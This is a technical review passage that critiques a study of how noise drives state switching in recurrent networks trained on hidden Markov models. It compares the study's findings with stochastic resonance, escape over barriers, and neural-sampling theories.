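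In their analysis, such a network maintains a sum through excitation within the active population. If the sum should keep 99.5% of its value from one step to the next, the active population excites itself enough to reproduce 99.5% of its activity. It also inhibits the other population, which keeps that population silent. Only new input can bring the sum through zero and switch which population is active.

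Nobody trained the HMM networks to add up their inputs, so the resemblance makes it plausible that the two populations accumulate noise. Torre and colleagues infer this accumulation from the weights but do not measure it. A direct test would check how well a weighted sum of past random numbers predicts each population's activity.

The paper describes no rule for assigning units to the populations. If units were grouped by their weights onto the kick neurons, the finding that each population excites one triplet and inhibits the other would partly follow from the grouping. Excitation within the populations and inhibition between them would not follow in the same way, so those weights are stronger evidence of a real structure.

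### One switch from start to finish

When the hidden state is in cluster A, the triplet that leads to B is silent. Judging by the signs of the weights, the more active population inhibits both this triplet and the other population.

New random numbers arrive at every step, and their effects last because each population feeds its activity back to itself. If a population kept 95% of its accumulated noise from one step to the next, about a third of one step's noise would remain after 20 steps, and the accumulated noise would have a standard deviation about 3.2 times that of one step's noise. The noise usually cancels out, and the hidden state stays in the cluster. Occasionally it adds up to a large shift in one direction, which weakens the dominant population, strengthens the other, and raises the triplet's pre-activations towards zero.

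The hidden state is in the kick zone. If the next random numbers push the triplet back down, the state returns to A. If they push it up, the kick neurons turn on, excite one another and inhibit the opposing triplet, and the state moves to B in a step or two. Torre and colleagues plotted the average activity of each group over several switches. The two populations alternated, and the kick neurons' activity rose sharply just before each transition.

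Mutual excitation can explain why the switch is so abrupt. Suppose each kick neuron excites the other two with a weight of 0.6. While all three are silent, these weights have no effect. If two are on, a push they share shrinks to 0.6 of its size at each step, but if all three are on, a push shared by all three grows by a factor of 1.2. A few units crossing their threshold can therefore create an unstable direction, which fits the unstable directions the researchers counted in the kick zones.

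The reported weights do not explain why the hidden state always moves around the loop in the same direction. In Fanthomme and Monasson's networks, the state moves back and forth along a bent line, so the way from negative to positive sums is the reverse of the way back. A loop needs something more. To see what, let p be the difference in activity between the two populations and k the difference between their triplets. Ignoring thresholds and treating the two sides as mirror images, one step is

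p(t+1) = a p(t) + b k(t)

k(t+1) = c p(t) + e k(t)

The reported weights make a, c and e positive. The state can rotate only if the eigenvalues are complex, which requires (a − e)² + 4bc to be negative. Since c is positive, b has to be negative, so the kick neurons have to act against the population that drives them, either directly or through other units. If b were positive, each population and its triplet would reinforce each other.

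The connections missing from the weight plots are those from the kick neurons back to the populations. Checking their sign would be easy and would show whether these groups can produce the rotation on their own. *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports a related result. It trains noisy networks to match both the average motion and the random spread of a target process, and concludes that populations with asymmetric connections can switch between attractors and also cycle through them.

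### Silencing and doubling parts of the circuit

Torre and colleagues tested the circuit by multiplying either the activity of a kick triplet or the noise drive it receives from its population by a factor μ. They started 60-step runs from both clusters. Each altered run began from the same hidden state and used the same random numbers as an unaltered run.

With μ = 0, the hidden state stayed in its cluster, both when the kick neurons were silenced and when the noise drive was removed. With μ = 2, it moved past the opposite cluster before turning, much as it does when the noise variance is higher. The same manipulations of units outside the noise-integrating populations did not disrupt the switching.

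Using the same random numbers makes the comparison much stronger. In the two-state HMM, about 5% of 60-step runs contain no switch, so a single run that stays in its cluster would be weak evidence. The unaltered run shows that the same noise produces a switch without the alteration.

The silencing experiment shows that the network needs the kick neurons to switch, but not that they start the switch. Because a triplet normally stays on in the cluster it leads to, holding it at zero also removes part of that cluster's activity. The hidden state might stay in A because nothing triggers its departure, or because it can no longer settle in B. Silencing the triplet only until the state would normally leave A, or only after the state has reached B, would help distinguish these explanations.

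Doubling the activity of the kick neurons also does not show whether they can start a switch. The triplet is silent in A, so doubling has no effect until the units have turned on. This explains why the state travels too far, but not what made it leave. A better test would be to add a small positive input to a silent triplet, with the noise unchanged, and see whether the hidden state leaves the cluster earlier.

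Removing the noise drive comes closer to testing the role of noise, but the paper describes it in two ways. In one description, the researchers change what the kick neurons receive from the population, which could also take away the steady excitation that the triplet needs to reach its threshold. In the other, they remove the input noise to the population, which could reduce activity throughout the network, since without biases all activity ultimately comes from the noise. Replacing the population's signal with its average value in that cluster would remove the fluctuations and keep the steady part. If the switching then stopped, the accumulated noise would be the likely cause of the switching.

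The controls are hard to judge because Torre and colleagues do not say how many control units they manipulated, or whether these were as active and as strongly connected as the kick neurons. It is also unclear how many units were available as controls, since about 74 remain outside the circuit if the two populations have about 70 units together, but only about four if they have about 70 each. Silencing a few nearly inactive units would leave the switching intact in almost any network, so a fair control needs units with activity and outgoing weights similar to those of the kick neurons.

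### What happens to the eigenvalues

Torre and colleagues also counted what they call critical eigenvalue pairs of the Jacobian, which they associate with rotation around the orbit. These pairs disappeared at μ = 0, but their number did not change at μ = 2. The researchers take the disappearance as a sign that the orbit has collapsed and the network has returned to a single fixed point.

Silencing the kick neurons may automatically produce part of this result. Multiplying a unit's activity by μ has the same effect on the next step as multiplying all its outgoing weights by μ, so at μ = 0 the three units no longer influence the rest of the network. Removing any three well-connected units could eliminate some eigenvalue pairs. The count would be more convincing if silencing three comparable units left the pairs in place. The explanation for the effect of removing the noise drive depends on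 how the researchers removed it. If they reduced only the random input, the weights stayed the same, and the pairs can have disappeared only because different units were active.

The unchanged count at μ = 2 is weak evidence about the size of the orbit, because a pair can move further into the unstable range without changing the count. The result is therefore compatible with the overshoot.

### The other HMMs and the lack of an independent test

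Torre and colleagues looked for the same circuit in networks trained on other HMMs. They analysed one network per HMM in detail, but did not run every analysis on every network.

| Analysis | Two-state chain | Longer chains | Fully connected | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of d₂ during training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights of the kick circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maps of kick-neuron pre-activations | Yes | No | No | No |
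| Silencing and doubling | Yes | No | No | No |

The networks for the longer chains have two kick triplets and two populations with the same pattern of weights. This fits the two slow regions in their orbits. The network for the fully connected HMM has three groups of kick neurons. Each group excites itself and inhibits the other two, and each pair of groups belongs to one of the three loops.

The evidence for that network is less clear-cut than it looks, because the researchers identified the noise-integrating populations separately for each loop, and the same unit can belong to different populations in different loops. The network may reuse its units this way, but identifying the populations separately also gave the researchers three chances to find a grouping that fits. The populations would be more convincing if the researchers had chosen them from activity before examining the weights.

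No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments on the kick neurons. A study of a different type of network shows why an untrained comparison would be useful. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers, which have no recurrent units, to predict the outputs of four-state HMMs. X grouped the networks' internal activity into four clusters and compared the moves between clusters with the HMM's transition probabilities, using a mismatch score that is zero for a perfect match.

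When the outputs gave clear information about the HMM's state, the mismatch was 0.114 for trained networks, 0.120 for untrained networks, and 0.379 with shuffled cluster labels. Because trained and untrained networks scored almost the same, the difference from shuffled labels doesn't show that training created the structure. Training made a clear difference only when the outputs were less informative, with a mismatch of 0.221 for trained networks and 0.271 for untrained ones. When the outputs gave very little information, neither kind of network did better than chance.

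The kick circuit needs a similar check. One could apply the same selection of triplets and populations to an untrained network, or to a trained one with shuffled weights, and see how often a similar pattern appears. The orbits are absent early in training, so the behaviour depends on what the network has learned, but that does not show how much of the apparent weight structure comes from training and how much from the selection of units.

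Torre and colleagues acknowledge that their HMMs are simple, with symmetric transitions and only two or three output classes, whereas natural behaviour often involves asymmetric transitions and more varied outputs. They mention preliminary analyses of animal behaviour that suggest the same mechanism, but give no results. A useful next step would be to train a network on an HMM with average dwell times of 10 steps in one state and 50 in the other. The two halves of the circuit could not then be mirror images, and the differences between them should show how the network sets its waiting times.

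## Hopping between stable states, noise-sustained cycling or resonance

The kick circuit shows which units take part in a switch, but not what kind of random process drives the switching. Noise might push the hidden state over a barrier between two stable states, keep it moving around a loop at irregular times, or produce a resonance, in which a certain amount of noise makes the cycling regular. Torre and colleagues argue for resonance, listing among their main findings that the mechanism "relies on self-induced stochastic resonance". These accounts make different predictions about how much the switching times vary and how those times depend on the noise level.

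### Escape from a well

Suppose a single quantity x moves downhill on a potential V(x) that has two wells, while noise pushes it about:

dx = −V′(x) dt + √(2D) dW

Here dW is a small Gaussian random step, and D sets the noise strength and is proportional to the noise variance. Most pushes die out, and x slides back to the bottom of its well. Now and then several pushes in the same direction carry it over the barrier. The physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out in 1940 how often this happens:

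escape rate ≈ C exp(−ΔV/D)

where ΔV is the height of the barrier and C depends on how sharply V curves at the bottom of the well and at the top of the barrier. The formula is accurate when the barrier is several times larger than D.

The exponential makes the rate very sensitive to noise. With a barrier of 1, the exponential factor is exp(−5), or 0.0067, at D = 0.20 and exp(−4), or 0.018, at D = 0.25, so the rate rises by a factor of about 2.7. If a network with two such wells switched every 20 steps on average at D = 0.20, it would switch about every 7.4 steps at D = 0.25, although the standard deviation of the noise would be only 12% larger.

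Escape has almost no memory, because x returns to the bottom of the well each time it fails to cross the barrier. The chance of leaving in the next step is the same after 5 steps as after 50, just as in the two-state HMM. The coefficient of variation, a common measure of regularity, is the standard deviation of the intervals between events divided by their mean. It is 1 for events that occur at random with a constant rate and 0 for perfectly periodic ones (Yamakou and Jost, 2019, *Control of coherence resonance by self-induced stochastic resonance*). Hopping between wells gives a value close to 1. More noise shortens the intervals, but they stay irregular as long as the barrier is high compared with the noise.

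### Resonance with a periodic input

In classical stochastic resonance, a weak periodic input tilts the two-well potential back and forth, but not enough to cause a switch without noise. With very little noise, x stays in one well for many periods of the input. With a lot of noise, it switches regardless of the tilt. At an intermediate noise level, the average wait between switches is about half the input's period, so x tends to switch each time the tilt favours the other well. According to *Experimental Observation of Coherence and Stochastic Resonances in an Electronic Chua Circuit*, researchers first proposed the idea to explain the periodicity of the ice ages.

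In stochastic resonance, a system's response follows a periodic input most closely at one nonzero noise level. The HMM-trained networks cannot show this, because their only input is a fresh set of independent random numbers at each step. Any resonance in them must arise without a periodic input.

### Coherence resonance

Pikovsky and Kurths (1997), in *Coherence Resonance in a Noise-Driven Excitable System*, found one way this can happen. They studied the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a simplified description of a nerve cell with a fast variable x and a slow variable y:

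ε dx/dt = x − x³/3 − y

dy/dt = x + a + D ξ(t)

The small number ε makes x fast, ξ is the noise, and D is now its amplitude. If a is slightly above 1, the model has a single stable fixed point and is excitable, meaning a small push dies away but a push above a threshold causes a large excursion before the model returns to rest. If a is slightly below 1, the model cycles even without noise.

Each noisy cycle consists of a wait for a large enough push, followed by the excursion. The wait is random and shrinks rapidly as the noise grows, while the length of the excursion hardly changes. If the wait is exponentially distributed with mean A and the excursion always takes time E, the coefficient of variation of the whole cycle is A/(A + E). It is 0.9 when the mean wait is nine times as long as the excursion, and 0.1 when the excursion is nine times as long as the mean wait. Stronger noise therefore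 makes the cycle more regular, but very strong noise also disturbs the excursion and makes the cycle less regular again.

With a = 1.05 and ε = 0.01, Pikovsky and Kurths found the most regular cycles at a noise amplitude of about 0.06. The average cycle shortened as noise increased, from 7 time units at an amplitude of 0.02 to 4 at 0.07 and 3.5 at 0.25. The signature of coherence resonance is therefore a dip in the coefficient of variation of cycle length at an intermediate noise level.

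The model has to be close to the point where it would start cycling without noise. DeVille, Vanden-Eijnden and Muratov (2005), in *Two distinct mechanisms of coherence in randomly perturbed dynamical systems*, showed that if *a* stays well above 1 and noise acts only on the slow variable, weak noise produces extremely rare, randomly timed excursions. Near the threshold, the noisy path is almost the same as the cycle that appears once the threshold is crossed.

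### Self-induced stochastic resonance

Noise on the fast variable can produce regular cycles much further from that threshold. *Self-induced stochastic resonance in excitable systems* (Muratov, Vanden-Eijnden and E, 2005) named this effect, which relies on a barrier that falls steadily before the system crosses it.

In the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, y barely moves during the time x needs to settle. For a given y, then, x moves in a potential with two wells, and noise can carry it from one to the other. Meanwhile y drifts in a predictable direction and lowers the barrier in front of x. Early on, the barrier is so high that an escape would take far longer than the drift. Later, an escape takes much less time than the drift. The jump therefore happens close to the point where the two times match. If s is the standard deviation of the noise on x, scaled as DeVille and colleagues do, that point satisfies

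ΔV(y) = ½ s² ln(1/ε)

After the jump, y drifts the other way and lowers the barrier for the return. Escape is still random, but the steady drift of y makes the jumps regular.

For s = 0.2 and ε = 0.0001, the condition gives a barrier of 0.184, at y = 0.40. The noise-free cycle, which exists when a is below 1, jumps at y = 0.67. The predicted period is 1.53, about half that of the noise-free cycle near the threshold. In the simulation by DeVille and colleagues, the jumps came at about y = 0.5 and the period was about 25% longer than predicted. According to the same formulas, doubling the noise variance would bring the jump forward to y = 0.25 and shorten the period to 0.92, so more noise makes the orbit smaller and faster. *Stochastic periodic orbits in fast-slow systems with self-induced stochastic resonance* (Zhu and Nakao, 2021) analyses such orbits with a distance-matching condition, based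 on the average first-passage velocity towards the boundary that the system has to cross.

The noise must also exceed a minimum level, or y reaches the fixed point before the barrier is low enough and the system gets stuck there. Muratov, Vanden-Eijnden and E, in *Noise-driven transition to quasi-deterministic limit cycle dynamics in excitable systems*, measured this in simulations of the Brusselator, a model of a chemical reaction. At very low noise, the intervals between large excursions were as irregular as those between random events with a constant rate. The average interval dropped sharply at a noise variance of about 0.02. The intervals were regular from about 0.05 to 0.5 and irregular again above that. With a timescale ratio of 0.01, their formula predicts a minimum of about 0.004, a fifth of the simulated value, so the theory is only a rough guide unless the fast and slow timescales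 are extremely far apart.

| Account | Without noise | Intervals between switches | Effect of more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping between wells | Stays in the well where it starts | Irregular, with a coefficient of variation near 1 | Much more frequent switches, still irregular |
| Classical stochastic resonance | Stays in one well despite the periodic input | In step with the input at the best noise level | Better, then worse, agreement with the input |
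| Coherence resonance | Rests at one fixed point, near the threshold for cycling | Most regular at an intermediate noise level | Shorter waits, with nearly the same path |
| Self-induced stochastic resonance | Rests at one fixed point, possibly far from that threshold | Regular over a broad range of noise levels | A smaller orbit and a shorter period |

Torre and colleagues found a single fixed point when they removed the noise, which is consistent with both coherence resonance and self-induced stochastic resonance. The two differ most clearly in how the orbit and its period respond to the noise level. The location of the noise does not fully distinguish them, because Pikovsky and Kurths also observed coherence resonance with noise on the fast variable.

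### Whether the HMM-trained networks resonate

In the body of the paper, Torre and colleagues write that the switching resembles self-induced stochastic resonance and that the network "appears to operate in an analogous regime", which is more careful than the wording in their list of findings. Their evidence is that two large populations alternate slowly and the kick neurons' activity rises sharply just before each switch. This shows a cycle with slow and fast parts, but not that the cycle is regular or that its regularity depends on the noise level.

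The natural test is to plot the coefficient of variation of the switching intervals against the noise level. The paper does not include this plot, although it could be made from the paper's runs at noise variances from 0.1 to 4. In those runs, the orbit grows with the noise, whereas under self-induced stochastic resonance it should shrink. A peak in task performance at a nonzero noise level would not replace this test, because Eckstein and Srinivasan found such peaks and traced them to a mechanism other than stochastic resonance.

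The noise also has a different proposed role. In the theory, weak noise acts on the fast variable while the slow variable sets the timing. In the circuit that Torre and colleagues describe, the slow populations accumulate the noise, so the timing itself is random. This mismatch does not rule the theory out, because the input weights can carry noise to every unit, including the kick neurons, and DeVille and colleagues showed that self-induced stochastic resonance can survive weak noise on both variables. For the theory to apply, though, the slow populations would have to drift steadily towards the next switch, with noise disturbing them only slightly. One could test this by averaging their activity over many runs that start from the same hidden state with different noise, since a steady drift would remain in the average and accumulated noise would cancel out.

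The separation of timescales is modest too. In the network for the two-state HMM, an average visit should last about 20 steps, and a transition takes about 2. If this ratio of 10 roughly equals 1/ε, the barrier at the moment of escape is only about 2.3 times the noise, compared with 9.2 times in the simulation by DeVille and colleagues. The jumps would then occur over a wide range of positions, and the cycle would be much less regular.

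### What the printed equations allow

The printed update rule has no bias terms, which raises a stronger objection. Without them, multiplying all the random numbers by a positive number c multiplies every hidden state and logit by c, so a different logit becomes the largest at the same steps as before.

The average dwell time and its coefficient of variation are therefore the same at every noise level. No noise level would make the cycling more regular than any other, and even arbitrarily weak noise would sustain a small copy of the same orbit. This rules out coherence resonance and self-induced stochastic resonance. It also rules out hopping over a barrier of fixed height, because the switching rate would then rise steeply with the noise. Any barrier in such a network must grow in proportion to the noise variance.

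The network is also not excitable. When it is at rest, doubling a push doubles the whole response, so no threshold separates small responses from large ones. One can test for such a threshold by switching off the noise, giving the resting network pulses that differ only in size, and checking whether the response jumps at some size.

The size of the orbit is another check. Its radius should scale with the standard deviation of the noise, but Torre and colleagues report that it scales with the variance. The two are hard to tell apart by eye at variances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, where the equations predict relative radii of 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2. Comparing variances of 0.1 and 1 would make the difference easy to see, because the radius should grow by a factor of 3.2 if it scales with the standard deviation and 10 if it scales with the variance.

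All this assumes that the networks have no biases, as in the printed equation. But Torre and colleagues draw the initial weights from the PyTorch library's default range for recurrent networks, and PyTorch's standard recurrent layer includes biases unless the programmer turns them off. The released code may therefore include biases, and if it does, the networks could have a best noise level after all.

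Biases would change the argument in a predictable way. Let b be the list of biases and multiply the noise by c. Dividing the update by c gives

h(t+1)/c = ReLU(W h(t)/c + U x(t) + b/c)

Raising the noise by a factor of c thus has the same effect on the switching times as dividing every bias by c, including any in the readout. At high noise the biases hardly matter, so the regularity should level off and the radius should again grow with the standard deviation. At low noise the biases dominate, and the network may settle into one state. Any optimal noise level for timing would have to lie between these extremes. Setting the biases to zero in the trained network and repeating the runs would test whether they create this optimum.

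### Irregular dwell times

The dwell times of the two-state HMM are a reason to doubt that the networks cycle regularly. They have a mean of 20 steps and a standard deviation of √0.95/0.05, or 19.5, so their coefficient of variation is 0.97. About 23% of visits last five steps or fewer, and 13% last more than 40. An almost periodic network, with a mean dwell time of 20 steps and a standard deviation of 4, would produce almost no visits that short or that long. Torre and colleagues describe the switching as "quasi-periodic" and also report a close match with the HMM, but the better a network matches the two-state HMM, the less periodic its switching has to be.

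The resonance papers usually measure the interval from one excursion to the next, which corresponds to a full trip around the loop rather than a single visit to one state. In the two-state HMM, a full trip consists of two independent visits, one to each state. Its length has a mean of 40 steps and a standard deviation of 27.6, which gives a coefficient of variation of only 0.69, so a value near 0.7 for full trips would not be a sign of resonance.

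Most of the measures that Torre and colleagues report reflect only averages. The residency times do too, so they do not show how much complete visits vary in length. The matched distance compares whole sequences, so it can detect overly regular dwell times. Among 100-step sequences from the two-state HMM, about 12% contain two or fewer switches and another 12% contain eight or more. The nearly periodic network in the example would almost always produce four to six switches. Its sequences would not closely match the HMM sequences with the fewest or most switches, which should raise the distance. For the networks with 100 or more noise inputs, the distance was close to that between two batches of sequences from the same HMM, which is evidence against strongly periodic switching.

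The strength of this evidence depends on how sensitive the distance is to regularity. Two batches from the same HMM are already some distance apart, and a moderate excess of regularity could be too small to detect against that baseline. One could measure the sensitivity by generating artificial sequences with the right mean dwell time and different amounts of regularity, then computing their distance from the HMM's sequences.

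Measuring the dwell times directly would be simpler. The largest logit is better for identifying visits than the sampled outputs, because an occasional odd output would split a long visit in two. Besides the coefficient of variation, it would help to plot the chance of a switch at each step of a visit, among visits that have lasted that long. This chance stays at 5% for the HMM. It is also nearly constant for hopping between wells, but for a clock-like cycle it starts low and rises.

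An orbit is most likely to fail to match the HMM on very short visits. In the HMM, 5% of visits last a single step and 14% last three steps or fewer. In an orbit, a hidden state that has just entered a cluster has to cross it and reach the next kick zone before it can leave. If no switch were possible in the first two steps and the chance were constant afterwards, with the mean still at 20 steps, the coefficient of variation would be 0.87. About a thousand visits would be enough to detect the difference from the HMM. A network with an orbit could therefore come close to the HMM's statistics and still have too few short visits.

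### Networks built to switch and networks built to cycle

Wells and one-way motion are not mutually exclusive. *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* shows this with networks that follow a chosen stochastic differential equation, which specifies the average motion and the random spread of a few variables y:

dy = f(y) dt + σ dw

The network has many more units than there are variables in y, and its weight matrix has the form W = Γ Wₛ, where Γ has one column for each variable. Such a matrix has low rank, which means that the recurrent input can push the activity in only a few directions. The external input and the noise are restricted to the same directions. The units' internal states u then stay on the flat surface u = Γ y + b, where y obeys

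dy = (−y + Wₛ tanh(Γ y + b) + Iₛ) dt + Bₛ dw

Here Iₛ is a constant input and Bₛ shapes the noise. The tanh term and Iₛ together form a feedforward network with one hidden layer, which can approximate any continuous function with enough units. Training adjusts this network until it matches f(y) + y, and adjusts Bₛ until the noise has the right size, without requiring the network to generate a sequence. Torre and colleagues' networks, by contrast, were trained only to reproduce output sequences and could develop any internal dynamics that produced them.

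The first design is a landscape V with four wells in a plane, built into a network of 256 units. With f = −∇V, the state moves downhill between random pushes, and the long-run probability of finding it at a point y is proportional to exp(−2V(y)/σ²). A constant input c changes the potential to V − c·y, which tilts the landscape and can make any chosen well the deepest. When the input changed halfway through a run, the state moved from one well to another, with the timing determined by the input rather than by a chance escape.

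The second design adds a rotating force R to the downhill motion:

f(y) = −∇V(y) + R(y)

R points along a closed curve drawn through the wells. Its strength is chosen so that it moves probability around the curve without any building up, which requires ∇·(Rπ) = 0, where π is the long-run probability density. The state then spends the same share of its time at each place as it would without R, but visits the wells in a fixed order. Networks of 128 units reproduced this cycling with three, four and five wells.

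To satisfy the condition, the researchers divided R by π, which makes the rotation weak inside the wells, where the state spends most of its time, and strong between them. A system with real wells can therefore look much like the clusters and fast transitions in the HMM-trained networks. A strong rotation can carry the state around without noise. If the rotation is too weak to carry the state out of a well, noise has to do so, and the waits can be as irregular as in ordinary hopping.

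In these designs, adding R does not change how often the hidden state visits each place, so a map of those visits cannot distinguish hopping from cycling. Telling them apart requires looking at the direction of movement, and the researchers offer two ways to separate out the part of a network that produces it.

One method splits the weight matrix into a symmetric part, in which any two units influence each other equally, and an asymmetric part. John Hopfield showed that a network with symmetric weights moves downhill on an energy landscape until it settles, so lasting rotation requires asymmetric weights. The researchers take the symmetric part to be the closest symmetric matrix that keeps the activity on the flat surface, because the usual choice, (W + Wᵀ)/2, would push it off. In a network that followed the Dadras system, a set of equations with chaotic behaviour, the symmetric part alone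 led to a single fixed point. In a network built to oscillate, the symmetric part alone made the activity grow without bound, and the asymmetric part kept it bounded.

The other way is to compare the noisy motion with the same motion played backwards. If the two are statistically the same, there is no net circulation. In general, the average motion f splits into a reversible part, which holds the state near the wells against the noise, and an irreversible part, which carries it around. In the second design these are −∇V and R. The entropy production rate measures the size of the irreversible part relative to the noise and is zero only when there is no circulation. The researchers also trained a matching split of the network's weights. In an example with three wells, the weights were much larger in the irreversible part than in the reversible part, and much larger in the asymmetric part than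 in the symmetric one.

Across their examples, the researchers found no direct relation between the asymmetry of the network's weights and its entropy production. Asymmetric weights would therefore be weak evidence of cycling in the HMM-trained networks. It is better to measure the circulation in the activity itself, most simply by counting trips around the loop in each direction while the noise is on.

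Most of these HMMs can be imitated without circulation. The two-state HMM moves from A to B as often as from B to A, so its output sequences have the same statistics forwards and backwards. The same is true of the longer chains, which move only between neighbouring states. Two wells without rotation could imitate the two-state HMM. The one-way loop in the trained networks therefore comes from how they generate the switches, and it can't be detected from the output statistics.

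The loop rules out a landscape with wells and no rotation, but wells with rotation remain possible. One could test for them by starting the network many times from the same hidden state, with the noise at its training level, and averaging the next step. The noise has to be on because a landscape that noise creates disappears when the noise stops. Repeating this across the plane of the orbit would map the average motion. If the average motion points towards a separate resting point in each cluster, the clusters are wells and noise has to push the state out. If it points along the loop everywhere, the state drifts around the loop by itself and noise mainly varies its speed.

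## Noise as a source of samples from a probability distribution

When a hidden state moves through a noisy landscape, the shape of the landscape determines how often the state visits each place. Supporters of the sampling view instead start with a probability distribution that a network ought to represent, and look for noisy dynamics that visit each state in proportion to its probability.

Suppose a network must estimate the angle of a blurred line, which is probably at 20° but may be at 30°. A noise-free network settles on one angle and does not indicate how probable that angle is. Noise keeps a sampling network moving between the activity patterns for the two angles, and the network spends more time in the likelier one. The noise is useful even though it makes any single reading less accurate.

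### Networks that embody a distribution

*Noise as a Resource for Computation and Learning* (Maass, 2014) contrasts two ways a brain could store a distribution over many variables. Neurons could store the probabilities as numbers and calculate with them, and noise would then only make the calculation less reliable. Or a noisy network could "embody" the distribution by generating samples from it, and other circuits could estimate probabilities from a few samples. For example, if a neuron that represents rain is active in seven out of ten samples, the estimated probability of rain is 70%.

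The classic example is the Boltzmann machine, a network of on-off units with symmetric weights wᵢⱼ and biases bᵢ. The units update one at a time, and unit i turns on with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ)/T))

where xⱼ is 1 if unit j is on and 0 if it is off, and T sets the amount of noise. Each state of the whole network has an energy E = −Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ − Σ bᵢ xᵢ, where the first sum counts each pair once. In the long run, the machine visits each state in proportion to exp(−E/T). Updating one variable at a time, given the current values of the others, is a standard statistical method known as Gibbs sampling.

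In a machine of two units with a weight of 2 between them and biases of −1, each unit turns on at T = 1 with probability 0.73 if the other is on and 0.27 if it is off. The machine spends 37% of the time with both units on, 37% with both off, and 13% in each of the two mixed states. As T falls to zero, it stays in whichever matching state it reaches first, so its activity no longer reflects that the two matching states are equally probable.

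Spiking neurons don't fit this theory directly. A spike's effect on other neurons outlasts the spike, so the process is not reversible, and the simple formula linking weights to probabilities no longer holds. Maass argues that basically any spiking network with enough noise still embodies some distribution. The claim's generality weakens it as an explanation, because a network can visit its states with stable frequencies that are irrelevant to its task. For the explanation to hold, those frequencies have to match a particular distribution that matters for the task.

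Some researchers design networks whose samples are guaranteed to match the target distribution. *Sampling on Discrete Spaces with Temporal Point Processes* (2026) describes a spiking network that provably samples from its target even though its neurons, like real ones, are less likely to fire just after a spike. An earlier method lost its guarantee when neurons had this property. *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* (2025) derives an attractor network whose updates perform Gibbs sampling from a posterior, the distribution over possible causes given an observation. The network can recover a face from a heavily corrupted image. These results show that neural sampling is possible, but because the networks were designed to sample, they don't show that ordinary training produces it.

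### Langevin sampling

For networks with continuous activity, the usual reference point is Langevin sampling. To sample from a density p(x), one follows

dx = (d log p/dx) dt + √2 dB

where dB is a small Gaussian random step. The first term, the score, moves x towards more probable values, and the noise spreads it out again.

To see why this works, imagine many copies of x with density q(x). The score carries copies past a given point at the rate q (d log p/dx). The noise carries them from crowded places to emptier ones at the rate −dq/dx. The net flow is

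J = q (d log p/dx) − dq/dx

If q equals p, the first term is p × (p′/p) = p′, which the second term cancels. Copies then don't accumulate anywhere, so if they start with the density p, they keep it. Under mild conditions, copies that start with a different density approach p.

The two-well equation in the previous section has the same form, with p proportional to exp(−V/D). Hopping between two wells is therefore Langevin sampling from a distribution with two peaks. Both descriptions can be true of the same network, since hopping concerns the timing of the switches and sampling concerns the share of time spent in each state.

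However, the share of time a network spends at each peak does not determine how often it switches between them. A good sampler switches as fast as it can, because each switch adds information. A network that imitates the two-state HMM has to stay in each state for 20 steps on average, which would make it a poor sampler of the HMM's output frequencies. So the sampling view, as stated so far, does not explain the long runs in Torre and colleagues' networks.

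For a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation v, the score is −(x − m)/v². With m = 3, v = 2 and time steps of 0.4, the Langevin rule becomes

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + 0.3 + 0.89 z

where z is a fresh standard Gaussian number. This is a single linear unit that feeds 90% of its activity back to itself. Its long-run mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2.05, slightly above 2 because the steps are not infinitely small.

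Without noise, the unit settles at 3, which is the correct mean, but its activity no longer represents the uncertainty. With half the noise, its standard deviation is only 1.03, so anyone who estimated the uncertainty from its samples would be overconfident. Removing the noise therefore improves performance if only the mean is measured, but badly hurts it if the whole distribution is.

Successive samples are also strongly correlated. The correlation between x now and x after k steps is 0.9ᵏ, so averaging over 100 steps estimates the mean only about as precisely as averaging five independent samples.

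### A cost on reliable responses

Few people would train a network to be noisy for its own sake. Aitchison, Hennequin and Lengyel (2018), in *Sampling-based probabilistic inference emerges from learning in neural circuits*, asked what happens if training can reduce the noise but reliability costs energy. Their first network has no feedback. It turns an image patch x of 256 pixels into the responses of 192 units:

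zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ + σᵢ ηᵢ

Here ηᵢ is standard Gaussian noise, and training sets its size σᵢ for each unit. The network is trained to reconstruct the patch from z while keeping the responses sparse, with most of them close to zero. Training on only these two objectives removed almost all the noise.

The model was then penalized for using energy. A neuron can become more reliable by averaging over more ion channels or synaptic vesicles. The average of N such elements has a standard deviation σ proportional to 1/√N, so if energy use grows in proportion to N, the penalty is proportional to 1/σ². With this penalty, the units stayed noisy, and their standard deviations closely matched those of the posterior over the causes of each image.

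The reason lies in a quantity from statistics, the variational free energy. One can read the reconstruction error as −log P(x|z), up to a constant, and the sparseness cost as −log P(z). Their sum is then −log P(z|x) plus a constant, so the network pays less for responses that are more probable under the posterior. The free energy is

F = average of −log P(z|x) − entropy of the responses + constant

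and it is lowest when the responses have exactly the posterior distribution. The network's total cost has the same first term, with the reliability cost in place of the negative entropy.

For Gaussian noise, the negative entropy is −log σ plus a constant. Since log a ≤ a − 1 for any positive a, setting a = (s/σ)² gives

−log σ ≤ ½ (s²/σ² − 1) − log s

where s sets the weight of the energy cost. The right-hand side is the reliability cost plus a constant, so the network's total cost is an upper bound on the free energy, and lowering it tends to bring the responses closer to the posterior.

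Minimizing an upper bound doesn't have to minimize the quantity below it, and a one-dimensional Gaussian shows how large the error can be. If the posterior has standard deviation v and the mean is right, the part of the cost that depends on σ is

σ²/(2v²) + s²/(2σ²)

The minimum is at σ = √(s v), halfway between s and v on a logarithmic scale. If the entropy replaced the reliability cost, the minimum would be at σ = v. For two variables with posterior standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, the best shared value of s is 0.8, which gives noise of 0.63 and 1.26. The more uncertain variable still gets more noise, but the noise differs only twofold while the posterior standard deviations differ fourfold.

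In their simulations, Aitchison and colleagues let the optimization choose s to make the bound as tight as possible. A real energy cost would have its own value of s. The result is not very sensitive to s, because multiplying the weight of the energy cost by 16 only doubles σ.

### From one noise level to a whole distribution

In the recurrent version, all units receive noise of the same size σ, and the feedback has to shape it. The network is linear:

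dz/dt = (−z + W z + input)/τ + (σ/√τ) η

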